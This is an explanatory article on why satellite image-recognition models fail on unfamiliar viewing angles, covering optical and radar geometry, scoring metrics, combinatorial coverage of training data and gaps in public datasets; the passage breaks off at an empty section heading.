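# Training-data gaps and sensitivity to viewing angle in satellite image recognition

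## How satellites image an object and how software learns to recognise it

Satellite image recognition uses software to find and name objects such as buildings, ships, aircraft, vehicles and roads in images taken from orbit. Mapping agencies use it to update maps, relief organisations use it to locate damaged houses after a storm, and armed forces use it to search large areas for equipment. The software learns from images on which people have already marked the objects, and it works best on new images that resemble the ones it learned from.

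The same truck looks very different in an image taken from straight above at midday and one taken from the side on a winter morning. Most of this difference can be calculated with basic geometry. A model trained on only some views can fail on another and still give high confidence scores, as an experimental US Air Force target-recognition system did in a test that the service disclosed in 2021.

### The angles

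A satellite's nadir is the point on the ground directly below it. The off-nadir angle is the angle at the satellite between the line to its nadir and the line to the scene being photographed. At 0° the camera points straight down, and larger angles give a more slanted view. The azimuth is the compass direction from which the camera views the object, so two images with the same off-nadir angle of 30° can show opposite sides of a building.

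Operators tilt their cameras because a satellite that only looked straight down would have to wait until its orbit crossed the target. Tilted, or off-nadir, collection lowers resolution but gives more chances to image a particular place, as Maxar tells its customers in *A unique perspective*. Airbus' two Pléiades Neo satellites can tilt by up to 52°, which lets them image any point on Earth every day, according to the *Pléiades Neo User Guide* (2023). Urgent images are often the most slanted. After Hurricane Maria, the first public high-resolution image of San Juan without cloud was taken at 51.9° off-nadir, according to *SpaceNet MVOI* (Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2019), which introduces a set of satellite images of Atlanta, Georgia, taken from 27 viewpoints.

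The off-nadir angle is measured at the satellite, but an object's appearance depends on the incidence angle, which is measured at the object between the line of sight and the vertical. The two angles would be equal on a flat Earth. Because the Earth is curved, the vertical at the object points in a slightly different direction from the vertical at nadir, and the incidence angle is larger by the angle between the two verticals.

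To get the size of the gap, draw a triangle between the Earth's centre, the satellite and the target. One side is the Earth's radius R, another is R plus the satellite's altitude H. The law of sines then gives

sin(incidence) = ((R + H) / R) × sin(off-nadir)

With R = 6,371 km and a satellite 770 km up, the factor in front is 1.12. An off-nadir angle of 10° becomes 11° at the ground, 30° becomes 34°, 45° becomes about 52°, and 54° becomes 65°. Beyond 63° the line of sight misses the Earth. The two angles are closer together for lower orbits. For a satellite at 694 km, Airbus' *Pléiades Imagery User Guide* (2021) gives 33.6° at the ground for 30° at the satellite. *Solution to Orbital Sampling Triangle*, a NASA bulletin by Green and Flug, gives an example at 350 km in which 62.96° becomes 70°.

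Dataset descriptions usually give the off-nadir angle, but the formulas for lean and occlusion use the incidence angle. Confusing the two causes little error at moderate tilts, but at 45° the error is 7°.

### What a slanted view does to an optical image

In an image at 0.5 m per pixel, a truck 3 m high, 2.5 m wide and 7 m long appears from straight above as a plain rectangle of 14 by 5 pixels. This gives recognition software very little detail to work with. Weir and colleagues note that objects in the everyday photographs of standard computer-vision collections usually measure 50 to 300 pixels along their longer side.

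Tilting the camera increases the ground sample distance, the width on the ground that one pixel covers, for two reasons. The satellite is farther from the scene, so each detector takes in a wider patch, and the line of sight meets the ground at a slant, which stretches the patch along the direction of view, as a tilted torch beam makes a long oval on a floor. Airbus lists pixels of 30 by 30 cm straight down, 35 by 42 cm at 30° off-nadir and 45 by 71 cm at 45°. At 45°, the distance to the scene grows from 630 km to about 940 km, which widens the pixel from 30 to 45 cm, and the slant stretches one side further to 71 cm. In the Atlanta images of Weir and colleagues, the ground sample distance rises from 0.46 m at 7.8° to 1.67 m at 54°. The truck's roof would fill some 80 pixels in the sharpest of those images and about six in the coarsest. Processing often hides this loss. Weir and colleagues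 resampled every view to 0.5 m per pixel, which restores the number of pixels but not the lost detail.

The truck's top also moves. A camera projects every point along its line of sight, so a point at height h lands on the image where that line would have reached the ground behind the object. The top therefore leans away from the satellite by

shift = h × tan(incidence)

For the 3 m truck, the shift is about 0.5 m (one pixel) at an incidence angle of 10°, 1.7 m (three and a half pixels) at 30° and 3.6 m (seven pixels) at 50°. From 770 km up, an incidence angle of 50° corresponds to 43° off-nadir. The formula leaves out perspective, which makes a roof look slightly larger because it is nearer to the camera than the street. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive the full expression for a pinhole camera and vertical walls in *LoDEOT*, and its perspective term depends on the ratio of the object's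 height to its distance. For a 100 m tower 770 km away, the correction is roughly one part in ten thousand, which is negligible for satellite images.

The side of the truck fills the gap between the base and the displaced top. Viewed side-on at 50°, at the same 0.5 m per pixel, the truck shows seven pixels of side and five of roof. Most of its image is now a surface that was invisible from above, with the doors, the wheels and the gap under the chassis. The azimuth determines which side is visible. From the front, the radiator and windscreen appear instead, and the lean runs along the truck's length.

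Nearby buildings also lean in the image and hide what is behind them. A building 10 m high hides 1.8 m of street at an incidence of 10°, and 11.9 m at 50°. Part of a tall vehicle can still show above the hidden ground, so at 50° the 3 m high truck disappears completely only within about 8.3 m of the building, which is enough to hide it if it is parked along the wall facing away from the satellite. In the Atlanta images, skyscrapers hide many smaller buildings in this way.

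A slanted line of sight also passes through more air, which increases scattering and distortion in hazy or humid weather, according to UP42's *Viewing angles*, a guide for buyers of satellite images. If the atmosphere is treated as a flat layer, the path is 1.6 times as long at 50° from vertical as it is straight down, and 2.4 times as long at 65°. Processing removes part of the effect. Airbus's standard correction removes scattering by the gases in the air, which is predictable and nearly uniform over a scene, but leaves haze, which, like thin cloud, varies from place to place.

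### Light and shadow

An optical satellite depends on the sun, and two more angles describe it. Sun elevation is the sun's height above the horizon in degrees, and sun azimuth is the compass direction from which it shines. On level ground an object of height h casts a shadow of length

shadow = h / tan(sun elevation)

The truck's shadow is 1.7 m long when the sun is 60° above the horizon and 8.2 m long when the sun is at 20°. The longer shadow spans 16 pixels, more than the length of the truck itself. Shadows are reliable enough for measurement. In *Building Height Estimation Using Shadow Length in Satellite Imagery*, Chaudhry, Qureshi and colleagues (2024) compute a building's height from its shadow and the sun's elevation.

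The sun's elevation also changes brightness. A flat roof receives light in proportion to the sine of the elevation, so at 20° the truck's roof gets about 40% of the light it gets at 60°. Software can correct for this by rescaling the brightness of the whole image, but that doesn't change where the shadows fall. Many imaging satellites pass overhead at roughly the same local time each day they visit. The two Pléiades Neo satellites cross the equator at about 10:30 a.m. on their daylight passes, so their images show most of the world in morning light, and the lighting varies mainly with season and latitude.

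An object's appearance depends on the combination of view and light, and here the satellite's azimuth relative to the sun matters most. If the sun is 40° above the horizon and the satellite is on the same side as the sun, at an incidence angle of 50°, the truck casts a 3.6 m shadow and hides the same 3.6 m of ground from the satellite. The image shows a brightly lit side and no shadow. From the opposite side, at the same incidence angle, the image shows a dark side with the full shadow in front of it. Almost none of the truck's pixels would match between the two images, even though the off-nadir angle and the sun's position are the same.

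The Atlanta dataset contains a real case of this. On 22 December 2009 the WorldView-2 satellite collected all 27 views of the same 665 km² in five minutes, so the sun barely moved between the first and the last. It was also low: a day after the winter solstice the noon sun over Atlanta reaches only about 33°, and a 3 m truck casts a shadow of at least 4.6 m. In images looking north, the camera faced the sunlit southern sides of buildings; in images looking south, it faced their shaded northern sides, and some buildings that stand out in one direction are barely visible in the other. (Weir and colleagues record azimuth as the direction of the look. The side from which the camera views the buildings is the opposite one, and anyone who combines datasets has to check which convention each supplier uses.)

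### How a radar image differs

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works by night and through cloud because it illuminates the ground with its own short radio pulses. An antenna sends the pulses and records their echoes. According to documentation from the radar-satellite operator ICEYE, the strength of an echo sets the brightness of a pixel, and the echo's travel time sets the pixel's position. The distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light. The antenna has to point to one side because, if it pointed straight down, echoes from equal distances to the left and right would arrive together and land on the same pixel.

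Early radars of this kind gave poor images because the beam of a small antenna spreads out on the way down, and no aircraft or satellite could carry an antenna long enough to keep it narrow. SAR gets round this by combining the echoes that a small antenna collects along its flight path, as if a single, very long antenna had collected them.

Radar engineers often describe the view by the depression angle, which is how far the sensor looks down from the horizontal, or 90° minus the off-nadir angle at the sensor. For an aircraft, the Earth's curvature hardly matters, so the depression angle nearly equals the angle between the beam and the ground. For a satellite, curvature makes the two angles differ, sometimes greatly. MSTAR, a US military collection of vehicle images that has been the field's main benchmark for more than 25 years, includes views at a depression angle of 15°. An aircraft can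 easily take such views, but a beam pointing 15° below the horizontal from a satellite 770 km up would miss the Earth. Aircraft and satellite data therefore have to be converted to the angle at the ground before they can be compared.

Because position in a radar image comes from distance, tall objects lean the other way. The top of a truck is closer to the antenna than its base, its echo returns sooner, and the image places it nearer to the sensor. Natural Resources Canada's *Radar Image Distortions* calls the result layover when the top's echo arrives before the base's and the top "lays over" the ground in front. Behind the object lies a radar shadow, ground that the beam never reaches and that sends back nothing. It always points straight away from the sensor, since the sensor is also the lamp. For level ground and an antenna far away, the layover is h × tan(depression) and the shadow is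 h / tan(depression). For the 3 m truck that gives:

| Depression angle | Top shifts towards sensor | Radar shadow behind truck |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.8 m | 11.2 m |
| 30° | 1.7 m | 5.2 m |
| 45° | 3.0 m | 3.0 m |
| 60° | 5.2 m | 1.7 m |

At 15°, a radar image of a truck is mostly a long, dark shadow behind a compact, bright shape. At 60°, the shadow is nearly gone, and the truck's upper parts appear over the ground in front of it. Both angles are among the four in ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types.

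Layover also mixes echoes from unrelated objects. In a town, echoes from the street, a façade and part of a roof can fall on the same pixels, which usually makes those pixels very bright, according to the University of Twente's *Layover* page. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) describes how radar shadows from buildings and roadside trees weaken a vehicle's echo, while layover from woodland adds echoes that do not come from the vehicle.

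Radar images differ from photographs most in how the object itself looks. A painted door scatters sunlight in all directions and looks much the same from 20° and from 25°. The same door reflects radio waves a few centimetres long more like a mirror. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a flat metal panel one metre across returns a strong echo when it squarely faces the antenna and almost nothing once it has turned by a little under one degree. An inside corner, where two or three surfaces meet at right angles, sends the beam back over a much wider range of angles. A vehicle therefore appears in a radar image as a scatter of bright points, each from a panel, edge or corner that reflects towards the sensor. In *Intrinsic Scatterer Representation for Forward Scattering Modeling of Complex Radar Targets*, Yue and Xu (2026) build simulated images from six such shapes, including the plane, the cylinder and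 the two kinds of corner. When the azimuth changes, some of a vehicle's bright points fade and others appear. Yue and Xu list this sensitivity to viewing geometry as one reason radar images are hard to interpret.

Points that stay visible can still change in brightness, because radar echoes that share a pixel reinforce or cancel each other depending on their reflectors' distances from the antenna. Two equal reflectors 30 cm apart, side by side across the beam, go from reinforcing each other to cancelling after a turn of about 1.4°. Nothing comparable happens in an optical image. *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, a tutorial by MSTAR programme designers Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), lists depression angle, moving parts such as turrets, and partial concealment among the conditions with a "profound impact" on a target's signature. They warn that a system which matches images against measured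 examples works only in the situations those examples cover.

### Learning from labelled images

A modern recognition model matches images to labels without storing a library of reference images. It is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in pixel values and produces a score for each possible answer. In training, a program feeds the model labelled images, measures how far its scores are from the labels, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of rounds, the scores fit the labels well. Training reinforces any pattern in the pixels that lowers the error, whether it comes from a truck, its shadow or the field around it.

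These models perform three main tasks. Classification gives one label to a whole image. For example, a model might classify a small radar image with a single vehicle in the middle as one of 40 vehicle types. Detection finds objects in a larger scene and draws a box around each. Segmentation marks the pixels that belong to an object, which is how software traces the outline of a building. Detection and segmentation require the model to locate an object as well as identify it, which makes them harder than classification in a way that matters a good deal for slanted views.

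People draw the labels, and their choices determine what a model must learn to predict. For the Atlanta images, specialists outlined 126,747 buildings once, on the most vertical view, and Weir and colleagues used the same outlines for all 27 views. Each outline therefore marks the ground on which the building stands. In a slanted image, the roof appears shifted away from that ground, so a model can score well only by predicting where the hidden base is.

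Developers train a model on some of their labelled images, the training set, and keep others back, the test set, to check it afterwards. How they divide the images determines what the test measures. Weir and colleagues split the Atlanta data by location, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, and kept all 27 views of a place in the same set. If they had shuffled individual images instead, most test buildings would also have appeared in training, seen from a few degrees away. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) explains that radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring azimuths are near-duplicates, so a fresh random split would put near-copies in both sets. MSTAR's standard test uses separate passes, with 3,671 training images at a depression angle of 17° and 3,203 test images at 15°. The angles differ by two degrees, so the 3 m truck's radar shadow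 would lengthen from 9.8 m to 11.2 m, and little else about the geometry would change.

### Scoring the answers

The usual score for classification is accuracy, the share of images given the right label. It has to be compared with chance, which depends on the number of classes. Random guessing gives 10% on the ten vehicle types of MSTAR and 2.5% on the 40 types of ATRNet-STAR, so an accuracy of 25% would be only 2.5 times chance on MSTAR but ten times chance on ATRNet-STAR.

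Accuracy is a poor measure when most of the image is background. Buildings cover only 9.5% of the pixels in the Atlanta training images, so a model that labelled every pixel "not a building" would be right 90.5% of the time without finding a single building. Weir and colleagues had a similar problem during training. Their segmentation models failed to identify building pixels when trained with a standard error measure, so the researchers had to add a second term that rewarded overlap with the true outlines.

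Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely a predicted outline overlaps the true one. It is the area the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together, so it ranges from 0 for outlines that don't overlap to 1 for identical ones. Weir and colleagues follow a common rule and count a detection as correct when its IoU is above 0.5.

A slanted view can lower the truck's score even if a model outlines its roof perfectly. Suppose the label marks the ground beneath the truck and the satellite views it side-on. At an incidence of 10°, the roof appears shifted by 0.5 m and the IoU is 0.65, which counts as a hit. At 30°, the shift is 1.7 m and the IoU is 0.18, so the same outline counts as a false alarm. The result changes from a hit to a false alarm at about 16°, or at about 38° if the satellite views the truck end-on, along its 7 m length. Large buildings are less affected,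 since a 2 m shift on a roof 60 m across leaves an IoU of 0.94. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *ObliCity*, criticise the usual scores for this. They argue that when roof outlines are imprecise, improving the predicted shift by three to five pixels hardly changes the score, so a method can score well on large buildings while putting their bases in the wrong place.

Counting hits and misses gives two numbers. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects that it found. The F1 score combines them:

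F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an image contains 100 trucks and a model reports 80 detections, 60 of them correct, its precision is 60/80 = 0.75, its recall is 60/100 = 0.60, and its F1 is 0.90/1.35, or about 0.67. F1 is lower than the plain average when precision and recall differ. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, F1 is 0.18, while the plain average is 0.55. But F1 doesn't show what kind of mistakes a model makes. Another model that finds all 100 trucks but also raises 100 false alarms has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1, and the same F1 of 0.67. The two models might be equally useful to someone counting vehicles in a depot, but not to someone choosing what to strike.

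### When the new images differ from the old ones

All these scores measure performance on images like those in the test set. A distribution shift, which is a difference between the images a model trained on and the images people use it on, can reduce a good score to almost zero. Weir and colleagues trained one model to outline buildings in Atlanta and another, of the same design, to outline them in Las Vegas. The Atlanta model reached an F1 of 0.68 on nearly vertical images of Atlanta and 0.01 on Las Vegas, while the Las Vegas model reached 0.62 on Las Vegas and 0.00 on Atlanta. Each model found practically no buildings in the other city, even though the researchers had matched the brightness and colour channels of the two sets of images.

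That shift combines differences in roofs, soil, vegetation and street layout. A change of viewing angle is narrower, because the objects and labels can stay the same while only the geometry changes, but it can still sharply reduce performance. A model trained on near-vertical views of Atlanta had an F1 of 0.59 on such views and 0.04 on the most slanted ones. Shaya's radar classifiers scored 83–89% at the single depression angle they were trained on, but 26% when the angle differed by 45°.

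## Why no training set covers every object, angle and light

Training on labelled images of every object, from every angle and in every light, could in principle prevent such failures, but a rough calculation shows why nobody has done it.

### Counting the views of one truck

Take the same truck and measure all compass directions from its front. Move the camera round it in steps of 5°, which gives 72 azimuths, and allow ten viewing elevations between straight down and a strong slant. Let the sun take 12 azimuths, 30° apart, and six elevations, 15° apart. The number of different views is

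72 × 10 × 12 × 6 = 51,840

All of these views show one truck in one setting. Ten backgrounds, four seasons and five configurations, such as an open or a covered load bed, multiply the total by 200, to about 10.4 million. *LEVIRDet* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the largest object-detection dataset for overhead images. The dataset has 2.56 million labelled objects in 159 categories, from ships to sports fields, which is about a quarter of the number of views needed for the single truck in this example.

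The step sizes are a choice, and the total depends heavily on them:

| Steps | Camera azimuths | Viewing elevations | Sun azimuths | Sun elevations | Views in one setting | Views in 200 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 24 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 2,880 | 576,000 |
| As above | 72 | 10 | 12 | 6 | 51,840 | 10.4 million |
| Twice as fine | 144 | 20 | 24 | 12 | 829,440 | 166 million |

The right step is the largest change of view at which a model still recognises the object, and it can be found only by testing. It differs between sensors. Radar needs no sun, which divides the count by 72, but a turn of about 1.4° can make the echoes from two reflectors on a vehicle cancel instead of reinforcing each other. Steps that small would mean 257 azimuths instead of 72.

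The count is too high in some respects. From straight above, the 72 azimuths all give the same picture of the truck at different rotations, and software can rotate one picture to produce the others. Some combinations of season and sun position never occur at a given latitude. But the count also leaves out haze, paint, neighbouring objects and partial concealment, and each of these would multiply it again, so the exact figure matters less than how it grows.

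Radar engineers faced the same multiplication in the 1990s. The MSTAR programme set out to test its software against a list of "extended operating conditions", and Keydel and colleagues explain how each of them changes a radar image. Besides a full circle of azimuths over a range of depression angles, the list includes the squint angle (how far the beam points ahead of or behind a right angle to the flight path), changes of configuration, and differences between individual vehicles of the same type. The software was meant to predict, from a physical model of the target, the radar image in a supposed situation and then compare the prediction with the real image, so MSTAR's designers did not plan to collect examples of every condition. Systems that learn from labelled images do not use this approach, so they depend again on which examples somebody has collected.

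### Covering pairs instead of everything

The count assumes that a model needs training images of every combination, which is probably too strict. Snow changes the ground around a truck in much the same way whichever side of the truck is in view. A model that has learned to recognise the truck from the left in summer, and has learned how snow changes images of other vehicles, might recognise the truck from the left in snow without training images of that combination.

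Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, put this idea into mathematical form. A model turns each image into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. Suppose that the list for a combination of two conditions is simply the sum of one list for each condition:

u(left side, snow) = u(left side) + u(snow)

If two conditions each have n possible values, there are n² combinations. Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others correctly, provided that the separate lists are sufficiently independent. With 72 values each, that means 144 combinations out of 5,184. Extending the same logic to the seven conditions of the truck example gives a minimum of 113 views, compared with 10.4 million. The 113 consist of one starting view and one for each of the 112 ways to change a single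 condition.

Few people would assume that the effects of object, angle and light simply add up, and combinatorial coverage, a method from software testing, offers a compromise. Engineers usually test critical software by checking that every branch of the code has run. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) argue that this does not suit neural networks, because what matters there is the input. They point out that accidents often involve several conditions at once, as when a camera failed to recognise a white truck. White paint causes trouble only against certain backgrounds, so a tester has to check paint and background together.

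The t-way coverage of a dataset is the share of all valid combinations of t conditions that appear in it at least once:

t-way coverage = combinations of t values present / combinations of t values possible

For t = 2, the measure counts pairs of feature values. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, give an example with an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl, each described by three two-valued features (hair or none, live birth or eggs, ocean or woods). The three features make three pairs, each with four combinations of values, so there are 12 combinations to cover. The four animals cover ten of them, or 83%. The dataset has no hairy animal that lays eggs and no egg-layer that lives in the ocean. Angles vary continuously, so anyone who applies the measure to them must first divide them into steps, as *Metric Learning Improves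 the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) notes, which again means choosing a step size.

In the truck example there are 4,278 possible pairs of values, and each image covers 21 of them. Covering every pair takes at least 864 images, because camera azimuth and sun azimuth alone form 72 × 12 = 864 pairs and each image shows only one of those. That minimum is one in 12,000 of the possible views. Covering every triple takes at least 72 × 12 × 10 = 8,640 images. Adding an eighth condition with ten values would multiply the number of possible views by ten but leave the minimum for pairs at 864.

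### What coverage has predicted for aircraft images

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted the measure to compare two datasets. Their version gives the share of combinations in one dataset that are missing from the other, so it ignores combinations that occur in neither. They tried it on a transfer problem, in which a model trained in one place has to work in another. The data were about 22,000 images of aircraft from southern California and 10,000 from northern California, according to Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*.

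A model trained on the southern images lost accuracy in the north, while a model trained on the northern images lost none in the south. The northern set was less than half the size but more varied. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) reports that it contained 98% of the pairs found in the south, whereas the southern set contained only 88% of those found in the north. The measure correctly predicted the direction in which accuracy would fall, but with only one pair of regions, a random guess would have had an even chance of being right.

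A later experiment tested which conditions matter. It used RarePlanes, a collection of aircraft images that includes 253 real satellite scenes, according to AWS's *RarePlanes* page. The researchers left one condition at a time out of the training set, trained a model from scratch each time, and compared its results on test images with and without that condition. They kept the training set size and model design the same. According to Lanus and Freeman's summary, resolution, type of landscape and hour of the day affected both precision and recall, season affected only recall, and the maximum off-nadir angle affected neither.

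The result for off-nadir angle is weak evidence that angle is harmless, though it seems to contradict the steep losses in the Atlanta images. The experiment did not detect an effect on F1 (p = 0.37), but this does not rule one out. Resolution also gets coarser as the camera tilts, so part of the effect of tilt may have been attributed to resolution. An aircraft on an open apron is also low and wide, with little around it to hide it, unlike a house between taller buildings.

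### When covering pairs is not enough

Some effects depend on more than two conditions. For example, the truck hides its whole shadow from the camera only when the camera and the sun are on the same side and the incidence angle and the sun's elevation add up to at least 90°. Because this depends on all four angles in the count, a dataset can contain every pair of angle values and still have no image in which the shadow is completely hidden. Guaranteeing every combination of the four angles takes 51,840 images, so the method no longer reduces the number of images needed to cover the geometry.

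Training also requires repeated examples of each combination. A model learns by many small adjustments, and Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a single example of a combination may not change its behaviour. In ordinary software, one test case is enough to find a fault, because the fault appears whenever the triggering inputs occur together. A set of 864 images that covers every pair could still be a poor training set, because it would show each pair of camera and sun azimuth exactly once.

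The most serious difficulty is that models do not separate conditions on their own. Uselis and colleagues trained models on simple images, such as coloured digits and rendered shapes, and withheld some combinations of conditions. The models were almost perfect on combinations they had seen, but in a basic test with three values per condition, accuracy on digits fell by around 78% on unseen ones. With four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy still fell by 60–80%. Training on a larger share of the combinations helped. With fewer than about 10% of them in training, the models did no better than chance on the rest; with 25–75%, they reached 60–80% accuracy; and above 75%, they passed 90% on most of the datasets. The additive structure that makes a few examples sufficient became strong only above 75%.

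So the argument for small datasets is partly circular, because a model can do without most combinations once it has already learned from most of them. The thresholds come from toy images with two conditions and may not hold for satellite images with seven. Large pretrained models did better than models trained from scratch, but they also improved with more varied training combinations.

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, had found the same pattern for viewing angle. Their tests included photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable and 15,000 rendered street scenes with five car models, each shown from five ranges of azimuth. They varied how many combinations of car and azimuth the training images covered, while keeping the total number of images fixed. With more combinations, accuracy fell somewhat on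 combinations in the training set and rose substantially on those left out of it. They also checked that the improvement was not merely due to the new training angles being closer to the test angles. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore buy different views before more of the same ones.

### Where the gaps come from

Images from different views are hard to buy, partly because most optical imaging satellites fly in sun-synchronous orbits. The Earth's bulge at the equator slowly turns the plane of such an orbit by about 1° a day, which matches the Earth's movement around the sun, so the satellite keeps crossing each latitude at nearly the same local time.

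Suppose a satellite always photographs a site at 45° north at 10:30 solar time. Over a year, the sun's elevation ranges from about 18° to 62°, but its azimuth stays between 132° and 158°. A hangar or launch pad does not turn, so sunlight always reaches it from the same 26° range of directions, and its images cover only one or two of the 12 sun azimuths in the count. Images of vehicles cover more because vehicles park facing different directions. An archive from morning satellites contains no afternoon light, however many images it has. Satellites in other orbits pass at varying times and can add it.

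Customers narrow the range further. A near-vertical image has smaller pixels, less lean and less hidden ground, so customers ordering images for mapping have good reason to request one. Researchers later build training sets from archives that reflect these orders. They also filter out slanted images. *deSEO* (2026) describes a pipeline that pairs satellite images of the same place to train software to remove shadows. Slanted views are common in its source collection, and the pipeline rejects pairs that fall outside its limits on azimuth difference, off-nadir angle or season. This keeps mismatched pairs from teaching the software the wrong thing, but it also removes difficult views before training.

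Clouds make many satellite images unusable for training. Christie, Fendley and colleagues (2017) discarded about 30% of the candidate images for *Functional Map of the World*, a collection of over a million satellite images of buildings and land use, as too cloudy. They note that months can pass before a satellite gets a clear view of a place. The losses fall mainly on cloudy regions and wet seasons. Coverage also depends on resolution. According to *EarthView* (2025), the European Sentinel-2 satellites cover the whole Earth every five days at 10–60 m per pixel, while commercial operators such as Maxar take images at up to 0.3 m per pixel on demand and at higher cost. Uniform coverage therefore exists only at resolutions where a 7 m truck is smaller than a pixel.

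Someone must then label the images. Yang and colleagues estimate that labelling their dataset took more than 10,000 hours, or about 14 seconds per object. At that rate, labelling the 10.4 million views of one truck would take about 40,000 hours. Reusing one set of outlines for every view, as in the Atlanta dataset, avoids most of this work, but it works only for buildings, because a truck can drive away between two passes.

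Viewing angle can also affect how people label images. Christie and colleagues had 1,938 locations in the United States that seemed likely to contain wind farms, but crowdsourced reviewers rejected many of the images. They write that this was probably because tall, thin towers are hard to see from directly above. The finished dataset therefore has few American wind farms, even though the country has plenty and satellites had photographed them.

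Military equipment has all these problems and some of its own. A new missile launcher has no image history. A rare one may appear at only two or three bases, so every image shows the same few backgrounds, and its owners may keep it in a shed or under a net. Even if an analyst collects 500 images of it, they cover less than 1% of the 51,840 views. Defense One's report on the Air Force test, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, draws a comparison with self-driving cars, whose developers can go out and record more pedestrians and traffic lights. Nobody can do that with Russian or Chinese surface-to-air missiles. The report adds that armed forces often have plenty of data of one type, such as overhead images, and very little of any other. In the Air Force test, however, the training images were oblique and near-vertical views were missing, so the gap can be at either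 end of the range of viewing angles.

Secrecy keeps many existing images out of public datasets and can also split a single organisation's data. Lanus, Lee and Freeman list restrictions on sensitive material among the ordinary reasons a dataset ends up in separate parts, and a model trained on one part misses the combinations in the others.

### What the public datasets contain

In 2019, Weir and colleagues wrote that almost all public collections of overhead images showed each place from a single, near-vertical angle. Their comparison lists two of the best-known detection datasets, DOTA and xView, as near-vertical. DOTA has 188,282 labelled objects in 15 classes and xView has about a million in 60, but a model trained on either can learn little about how objects look from the side.

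SpaceNet MVOI, a dataset of Atlanta images, was an attempt to fill a gap in training data. Its creators knew of only one other commercially available collection like it, even counting images behind suppliers' paywalls. They considered a dataset that varied angle, season, place, weather, sensor and light together "impossible with existing imagery". The 27 Atlanta views also leave gaps. Those looking south are all within 32.5° of vertical, while those looking north reach 54°. Sorted into three bands of tilt and two directions, the views cover five of the six combinations. The camera directions all lie within one half of the compass, and the sun is in a single position throughout.

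Functional Map of the World has a wider range of off-nadir angles, from 0.2° to 57.5°, and each image comes with the camera's angles, the sun's azimuth and elevation, and the time. But 21% of its image sequences have only one view, and 95% have ten or fewer. The views of a place also span 3.8 years on average, so a change of angle usually comes with a change of season, light or the place itself. The dataset covers 207 countries and territories unevenly, with 18,750 sequences from the United States and 1,713 from the Czech Republic, but only 72 from Pakistan and 35 from Afghanistan. Its classes are kinds of site, such as airports and barns, so it has no labels for types of vehicle.

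Newer datasets have mostly expanded in other ways. *SatDepth* (2025) records the full range of satellite and sun angles for its images of four areas, but its labels give the position and height of points on the ground and do not name objects. LEVIRDet (2026) has far more classes than its predecessors, including 45 types of aircraft, 71 of ship and 13 of vehicle. Google and Baidu map services supplied 52% of its images, and its other sources include DOTA and two smaller datasets that Weir and colleagues also list as near-vertical. It also takes some images from Functional Map of the World, so it includes some slanted views.

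| Dataset | What the labels name | Off-nadir angle | Light and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOTA | 15 classes of object | Near-vertical | Mainly Google Earth images |
| xView | 60 classes of object | Near-vertical | Generally one view per place |
| Functional Map of the World | 62 kinds of site | 0.2–57.5° | Sun angles recorded; 207 countries and territories |
| SpaceNet MVOI | Buildings | 7.8–54° | One sun position; one city |
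| SatDepth | No objects | Varied and recorded | Sun angles recorded; four areas |
| LEVIRDet-159 | 159 classes of object | Mixed sources | Over half from map services |

The coverage of much of this material is hard to work out. Christie and colleagues note that Google Earth images lack the metadata that their own dataset supplies. Yang and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate each image's ground sample distance from its pixels, because the recorded figure may be missing or inconsistent. An auditor might have to estimate the off-nadir angles as well.

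The labelling rule may add another gap. To avoid guesswork, annotators named the exact type of an aircraft, ship or vehicle only where the image showed enough detail, and otherwise used a broader label such as "ship". Precise labels cover 27% of the objects. They are probably rarer in slanted images, which have coarser pixels, so a model would learn the exact types mainly from less slanted images.

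Radar collections control the angles more carefully but cover few objects: ten vehicle types in MSTAR's standard test and 40, all civilian, in ATRNet-STAR.

### Rare classes

Models tend to be more accurate on concepts that appear more often in their training data, and Uselis and colleagues cite several studies in which performance depended on this frequency. Christie and colleagues tried to correct for it by giving errors on rare classes more weight during training, but saw no improvement. Lanus, Lee and colleagues deliberately skewed the frequency of combinations, using older learning algorithms and one public dataset. Performance sometimes fell and sometimes rose. Standard measures of a feature's importance did not predict which would happen, and adding more data did not always undo the effect.

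Targeted additions have worked better. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) describes how to find the broadest categories of missing data, such as "any vehicle in snow", so that a dataset's owner can decide which gaps to fill when covering every combination may be impossible. Filling those gaps improved results for the under-represented groups. Lanus and Freeman report that in the aircraft work, adding a few target images chosen to fill missing combinations gave higher accuracy than adding the same number at random.

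There may be almost no images of a rare object from a rare angle to add to a training set. Suppose a dataset of a million labelled objects includes 1,000 examples of one type of launcher, and 2% of the dataset's images are more than 40° off-nadir. If the launcher is as likely as other objects to appear in those images, about 20 of its examples are that far off-nadir, so at least 52 of the 72 camera azimuths have none.

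## Why recognition does not carry over to a new angle

If a model had viewpoint invariance, meaning that it gave the same answer for the same object from every angle, it would not matter that the training set never shows a launcher from 52 of its 72 directions. Researchers worked out in the 1990s which sets of objects make this possible. Only experiments can show whether a trained network achieves it for those sets.

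### Why no formula works for every object

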